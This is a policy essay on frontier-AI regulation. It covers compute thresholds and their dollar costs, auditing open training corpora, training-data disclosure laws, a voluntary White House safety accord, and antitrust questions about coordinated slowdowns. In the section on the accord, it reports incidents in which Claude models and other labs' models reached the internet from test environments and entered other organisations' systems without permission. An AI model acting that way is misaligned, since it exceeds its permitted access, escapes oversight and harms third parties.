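Concentration makes one part of a regulator's job easier, because a few large developers are simpler to watch than many small ones. By the usual cost formula, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 70 million GPU-hours, so a developer who wants to finish in three months needs about 32,000 H100s. Few companies have clusters that large, and their data centres are hard to hide. Epoch AI estimated the size of GPT-4.5's final run partly from satellite images, a method that would not work for the 64 chips used for Mangosteen.

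A developer can also estimate the FLOP of a training run before it starts, whereas dangerous abilities only show up in tests of a trained model. Lawmakers have therefore used compute thresholds, which give developers extra duties above a set amount of training FLOP.

### The thresholds in dollars

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10^25 FLOP. The developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks, test the model, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft. The Commission's 2025 guidelines treat training above 10^23 FLOP as a sign that a model is general-purpose, which brings lighter duties on documentation, copyright and training data.

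California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, and New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, both set a training-compute threshold of 10^26 FLOP. The heaviest duties fall on developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. In California, these companies must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and send state officials summaries of the risks from models the companies use internally.

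The table prices each threshold at 40 per cent utilisation.

| Threshold | Where it applies | GPU-hours | Cost at $2 an hour | Cost at $2.95 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^23 FLOP | EU, general-purpose models | 70,000 | $140,000 | $210,000 |
| 10^25 FLOP | EU, systemic risk | 7 million | $14 million | $21 million |
| 10^26 FLOP | California and New York | 70 million | $140 million | $210 million |

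At the 30 per cent utilisation that Olmo 3's run achieved in practice, each cost would be a third higher.

California's SB 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, and the version of the RAISE Act that New York's legislature passed in 2025 both covered only models whose training compute cost more than $100 million. As computing gets cheaper, the same training run can fall below that threshold. If a dollar buys 1.49 times as much compute each year, as Epoch AI estimates for AI chips, a run that costs $140 million now would cost about $94 million a year later, and an identical model would no longer be covered.

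A threshold in FLOP has the opposite problem, because it covers cheaper and cheaper runs over time. At the same rate of improvement, the cost of reaching the EU's threshold would fall from $14 million to about $4 million in three years, which many start-ups could afford.

### How many models exceed them

Epoch AI had identified more than 30 models above 10^25 FLOP by June 2025. Far fewer had passed 10^26. GPT-4.5 probably had, since its estimated GPU-hours imply about 2.7 × 10^26 FLOP at 40 per cent utilisation, and Epoch AI put xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4 at 4 to 5 × 10^26. These are estimates, because the leading companies rarely publish their training compute, and the counts have grown since. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts 103 to 306 models above 10^25 by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 above 10^26.

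If the compute used to train frontier models grows fivefold each year, it will rise from the 10^25-operation threshold to the 10^26 threshold in only about 17 months.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Above 10^25 | Above 10^26 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marin, 8 billion parameters | 6 × 10^23 | no | no |
| Olmo 3, 32 billion parameters | 1.1 × 10^24 | no | no |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | no | no |
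| Apertus, 70 billion parameters | 6.3 × 10^24 | no | no |
| Llama 3.1, 405 billion parameters | 3.8 × 10^25 | yes | no |
| GPT-4.5 | about 2.7 × 10^26 | yes | yes |

All the non-profit and university models are below the EU's threshold, so the rules for systemic risk have not applied to them so far. That may change, because the European competition that Domyn's consortium won calls for a model with the equivalent of at least 400 billion parameters. Training a dense model of that size on 20 tokens per parameter would take 1.9 × 10^25 FLOP, so the EU would be funding a model that its own law presumes to be a systemic risk.

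### What a FLOP count misses

If the consortium builds a mixture of experts instead, it could stay well under the threshold. DeepSeek-V3, which is larger, took only a third of 10^25 FLOP to train.

Distillation gets around the threshold in a similar way. Alibaba trained the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 on about 18 trillion tokens, which took about 3.5 × 10^24 FLOP. Generating 4 billion tokens of DeepSeek-R1's answers and training on them adds about 10^21 FLOP, less than a thousandth of that. The resulting model came within ten points of R1 on the GPQA science questions. The AI Act's preamble counts synthetic data generation and fine-tuning towards the total, but here they add too little to matter.

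Ordinary progress in training methods also weakens a fixed compute threshold. If the compute needed for a given performance falls 16-fold a year, the median in the LessWrong estimate, a model trained with 10^25 FLOP next year will match one trained with 1.6 × 10^26 today. The estimate may be too high, but even if the fall is only fourfold a year, the compute needed to match a model trained with 10^26 FLOP today would drop below the EU's threshold of 10^25 in less than two years.

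Neither the EU nor the states count the trial runs that come before a model's final training run. A company that spends a tenth of its R&D compute budget on final runs, as OpenAI did in 2024, would spend about $1.4 billion on R&D compute in total for one final run at the US threshold. Leaving out trial runs matters if some of the risk comes from models that the company uses for its own research and never releases. California's summaries of internal risks cover some of this gap, but the companies write them.

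Compute is also only a rough guide to danger. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered and unfiltered models took almost the same compute to train, but only the unfiltered ones learned the hazardous material. A specialised biology model trained with a tiny fraction of 10^25 FLOP could be dangerous.

Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, accept most of these limits and argue that regulators should use compute as a first filter to decide which models deserve a closer look, then base safety measures on tests. That seems right, and the EU's law partly works this way. The Commission can designate a model below the threshold as a systemic risk based on its abilities and number of users, and the developer of a model above it can argue that the model poses no such risk. The threshold works well for excluding thousands of small projects with almost no burden on anyone.

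### Why outsiders can't check a frontier model

High training costs make developers easier for governments to find, but they make it much harder for anyone else to check what the developers claim. To show that some of the text in a corpus causes a behaviour, a researcher has to train one model with that text and one without it. Each run costs about $29,000 for models the size of O'Brien and colleagues', and would cost about $390 million for models the size of GPT-4.5. The largest grant in the UK's public programme would cover 2 per cent of one run at 10^26 FLOP.

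Outsiders usually can't read a company's training corpus. Lawyers for the New York Times got access to OpenAI's training data only through the newspaper's lawsuit. In November 2024 they told the court that they and their experts had spent more than 150 hours searching it on machines that OpenAI provided, and that OpenAI's engineers had then erased some of the results, apparently by accident. Few researchers could do the same, and most of what the lawyers learn stays confidential.

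Open-weight models help with only part of the problem. A researcher can test what a model does, retrain it cheaply and look at its internal calculations. But without the training text, the researcher often can't tell whether the model worked out an answer or copied it.

### What a fully open corpus makes possible

Anyone can inspect the training data of Olmo. *OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) describes a tool from the Allen Institute for AI that compares a model's answer with its whole training text, about 4.6 trillion tokens, in a few seconds. The tool finds the longest stretches of the answer that occur word for word in the training data, keeps the most distinctive ones and shows the documents that contain them. A user can then check whether a surprising claim has a source, or whether a poem is somebody else's. A match doesn't prove that the model learned the passage from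 that document.

Open text also lets researchers check benchmark scores. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Infini-gram mini*, searched web crawls for questions from well-known tests and found up to 40 per cent of the questions in SQuAD, a reading test. A model trained on those pages may have seen the answers.

Authors have benefited too. In 2023 Alex Reisner of *The Atlantic* identified most of the titles in Books3 and published a searchable list. Writers could use it to check whether their work was in the Pile because EleutherAI had documented its sources. Companies that used the same books without disclosing it were much harder to challenge.

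Auditing an open corpus costs much less than training on it. The estimates below are for the 5.9 trillion tokens in the Olmo 3 mix. They use a price of $2 per GPU-hour and the prices Ettinger and colleagues paid for processors.

| Task | Cost |
|---|---|
| Storing the text for a month | $500 |
| Building a full-text search index | $5,800 |
| Scoring every document for one topic with a neural classifier | $4,700 |
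| Looking for hazardous biology, with the two-stage filter from *Deep Ignorance* | $62,000 |
| Total | about $73,000 |

The index estimate assumes the speed that Xu and colleagues reached, 46 TB of text in 50 days on one machine with 128 processors. The hazard search accounts for most of the cost, partly because O'Brien and colleagues' chips were often idle, so a careful auditor could probably do it for much less. Even with that idle time, the whole audit comes to under 3 per cent of the $2.75 million that the model cost to train. That excludes staff, who would have to read the documents that the programs flag.

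An audit of a closed frontier corpus would probably cost a similar amount per token. What stops it is secrecy.

### Disclosure laws

The EU and California now require developers to describe their training data. The EU rule covers every general-purpose model, including open-source ones, and requires a public summary in a standard format. In the Commission's template, developers name the large public datasets they used, list the main websites they collected text from (the top tenth by amount of text), and describe licensed, user and synthetic data in general terms. Developers of models already on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

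The template requires much less detail about size. A developer only has to say whether the training text had fewer than 1 billion tokens, between 1 billion and 10 trillion, or more than 10 trillion. The Pile and the Olmo 3 mix, which is 20 times as large, fall in the same band. The list of websites is more useful because publishers can check whether their sites are on it, but a small site is unlikely to appear even if the developer used every page.

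California's AB 2013, in force since January 2026, applies to generative AI systems of any size released since 2022. Developers must post a summary of their training data covering, among other things, its sources, whether it includes copyrighted or personal material, whether they bought it and when they collected it. They can give the amount of data as a general range. xAI sued at the end of 2025, arguing that the law would force it to give away trade secrets, and in March 2026 a federal judge declined to suspend the law while the case continued.

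So far, the most informative documents published under these laws cover models whose developers had already released or documented their data. Hugging Face, for its SmolLM3 model, and the team behind Apertus both filled in the EU's template easily for this reason. OpenAI and Anthropic posted documents for California that describe kinds of source, such as public web pages, licensed material, users' data and generated text, but don't list the datasets. A writer can't use them to find out whether either company used a particular blog.

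### The White House Accord

At the federal level, the United States relies on companies' promises. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of the five largest developers (Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX) and the chipmaker Nvidia. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's name for AI. Microsoft and Amazon, which supply much of the developers' computing, did not sign.

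According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the two-page accord asks for four layers of control. Developers should monitor what their models can do during training and use, including risks from cyberattacks and from biological and chemical weapons, and make sure models don't break into computer systems. An internal team should check that these controls work, and an external auditor should check them again. A committee of independent board members should oversee all of it. The passage on break-ins follows incidents at three signatories. Anthropic reported four cases in which Claude models got into other organisations' systems without permission after reaching the internet from test environments, and OpenAI and Meta disclosed similar problems.

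The companies and the administration's AI task force did not agree on dates for the Accord until December. Stan (2026) lists the dates in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*.

| What each company promised | By |
|---|---|
| A safety monitoring team of its own staff | 31 December 2026 |
| An outside auditor under contract | 31 December 2026 |
| A public plan, with dates, for technical controls | 31 December 2026 |
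| Basic company rules for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| A compliance review by independent directors (a goal, not a firm promise) | 31 January 2027 |

The auditors have no binding deadline, and the commitments remain voluntary. Trump told reporters that the Accord was morally binding and that AI companies should police themselves. In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves".

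The auditors are the most promising part, since they could see the training data and experiments that outsiders can't. But each company hires its own auditor, who reports to that company's board. Financial auditors have the same conflict of interest, and since 2002 the United States has had a board that sets their standards and inspects their work. The Accord creates no such board. Its signatories have agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, so for now the companies will write the rules their own auditors apply.

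### The regulator's dependence on the regulated

Governments would struggle to check these companies by themselves. A single run at 10^26 FLOP would occupy all of Isambard-AI for about 18 months. Regulators therefore test the model the developer provides, on the developer's terms, and usually rely on the developer's account of how much compute and what text went into it.

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, proposed a partial remedy in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026). He called on every frontier developer to give outside evaluators, such as the non-profit METR, continuing access like an employee's. They would report incidents and examine the training process as well as the finished model. Anthropic committed to this without waiting for its rivals and has since begun working with such evaluators. Amodei cites banking as a precedent, since government supervisors sometimes work inside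 banks. His proposal is weaker, though, because a bank can't dismiss its supervisor. An evaluator who depends on a company's invitation has a reason to be tactful, at least until a law guarantees the access. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out five principles for such a law: embedded evaluators, risk assessments, testing and auditing, limits on AI systems improving themselves, and a slower pace at the frontier.

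Lawmakers also depend on the companies for expertise, and sometimes for the text of the law. In October, a draft AI bill written by Anthropic leaked. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz judged it stronger than an existing proposal, the Frontier Act, in some ways and weaker in others, and in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) he called it "not clearly superior to passing nothing" because it would have overridden so much state law.

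Critics suspect that the leading companies want rules that keep competitors out. When Amodei called for mandatory testing in June, Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) predicted accusations that Anthropic was trying to lock in its own dominance. How fair this suspicion is depends on how large a training run must be before the rules apply. If testing and audits cost a developer $5 million a year, they would add less than 4 per cent to the cost of a $140 million run, so a rule that starts at 10^26 FLOP would hardly raise the already very high barrier to entry. But $5 million is nearly twice the cost of training the largest Olmo 3 model. A high threshold spares small developers this expense, which is a good reason to keep one despite its faults.

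### Safety talks and antitrust law

An agreement among the leaders to slow down is harder to defend against the same charge. US antitrust law forbids agreements between competitors that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some, such as price fixing, almost automatically, and judge most others by the "rule of reason", which weighs the harm to competition against the benefits. An agreement by five companies to share test methods would probably pass, but one to delay new models looks more like an agreement to sell customers a worse product.

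In July 2026, more than 1,200 people at the leading labs, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, asked the US government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that became necessary (Fortune, 2026). In September, Amodei proposed that developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. He acknowledged that some of this would need government support, and asked the government to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, welcomed federal safety requirements but did not think the companies had to wait for an exemption.

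Six days after the essay, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on behalf of all such subscribers. According to *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI* (Huamani, 2026), they claim that the companies agreed to develop AI more slowly than competition would have required, which makes a subscription worth less. They object to private agreement among rivals, but not to a company slowing down by itself or to companies asking Congress for regulation or an exemption.

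The plaintiffs have to prove that there was an agreement. Their main evidence is that Altman, Elon Musk of SpaceXAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind all publicly endorsed Amodei's essay on the day it appeared. The companies can answer that each leader was only expressing an opinion. A statement by Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief, that OpenAI had already been working with Anthropic and Google for several weeks could be more awkward for them, according to Deccan Chronicle's *OpenAI Says It’s Working With Anthropic, Google on AI Safety* (2026). That work could help the plaintiffs a lot if it covered the pace of development, but it does little for them if it covered only safety methods.

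A waiver from the government's antitrust agencies might not have prevented the suit. The Justice Department can issue a business review letter stating whether it intends to challenge a plan, but the letter doesn't stop customers from suing. Only Congress could give full protection, and Senator Josh Hawley, a Republican, said there was "no world" in which he would agree to it. The administration is also critical of the idea, according to Law360's headline *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield* reports that Andrew Ferguson, who now chairs the FTC, doubted the sincerity of companies that want safety rules and antitrust exemptions at once. Ferguson is also a vice chair of the task force that oversees the Accord, under which the same companies have promised to meet regularly.

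The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) collects the views of antitrust specialists, most of whom also oppose an exemption and prefer guidance from the agencies. One warned that industries have a long history of setting anticompetitive standards in the name of safety. Another pointed to the Supreme Court's 1978 decision against the National Society of Professional Engineers. The society had banned its members from competing on price, arguing that low bids would lead to unsafe buildings, and the Court refused to accept safety as a reason for suppressing competition. That precedent is a serious obstacle to any private agreement on pace, even if the companies sincerely want it for safety.

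Antitrust law gives competitors much more room to work together on safety if they don't coordinate the pace of development. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing legal routes already offer several degrees of protection. Under a 1984 law, for instance, competitors who notify the government of a joint research project face only actual damages if they lose an antitrust lawsuit, instead of the usual triple damages. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) calls the request for an exemption "a ruse" and proposes its own way to structure the talks.

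An agreement limited to the leaders might not protect them for long. Amodei hopes slowing down could give safety research an extra year or two. At the median rate in the LessWrong estimate, a follower with a tenth of the leaders' compute would reach the present frontier in about ten months. After that, the pace would depend on companies outside the agreement. A legal limit on every developer would avoid this, but it would also tend to preserve the existing ranking, with Anthropic near the top. Karpf (2026) points out in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Anthropic is currently winning the race that Amodei, its chief executive, wants to slow, and argues against leaving the decision to the industry.
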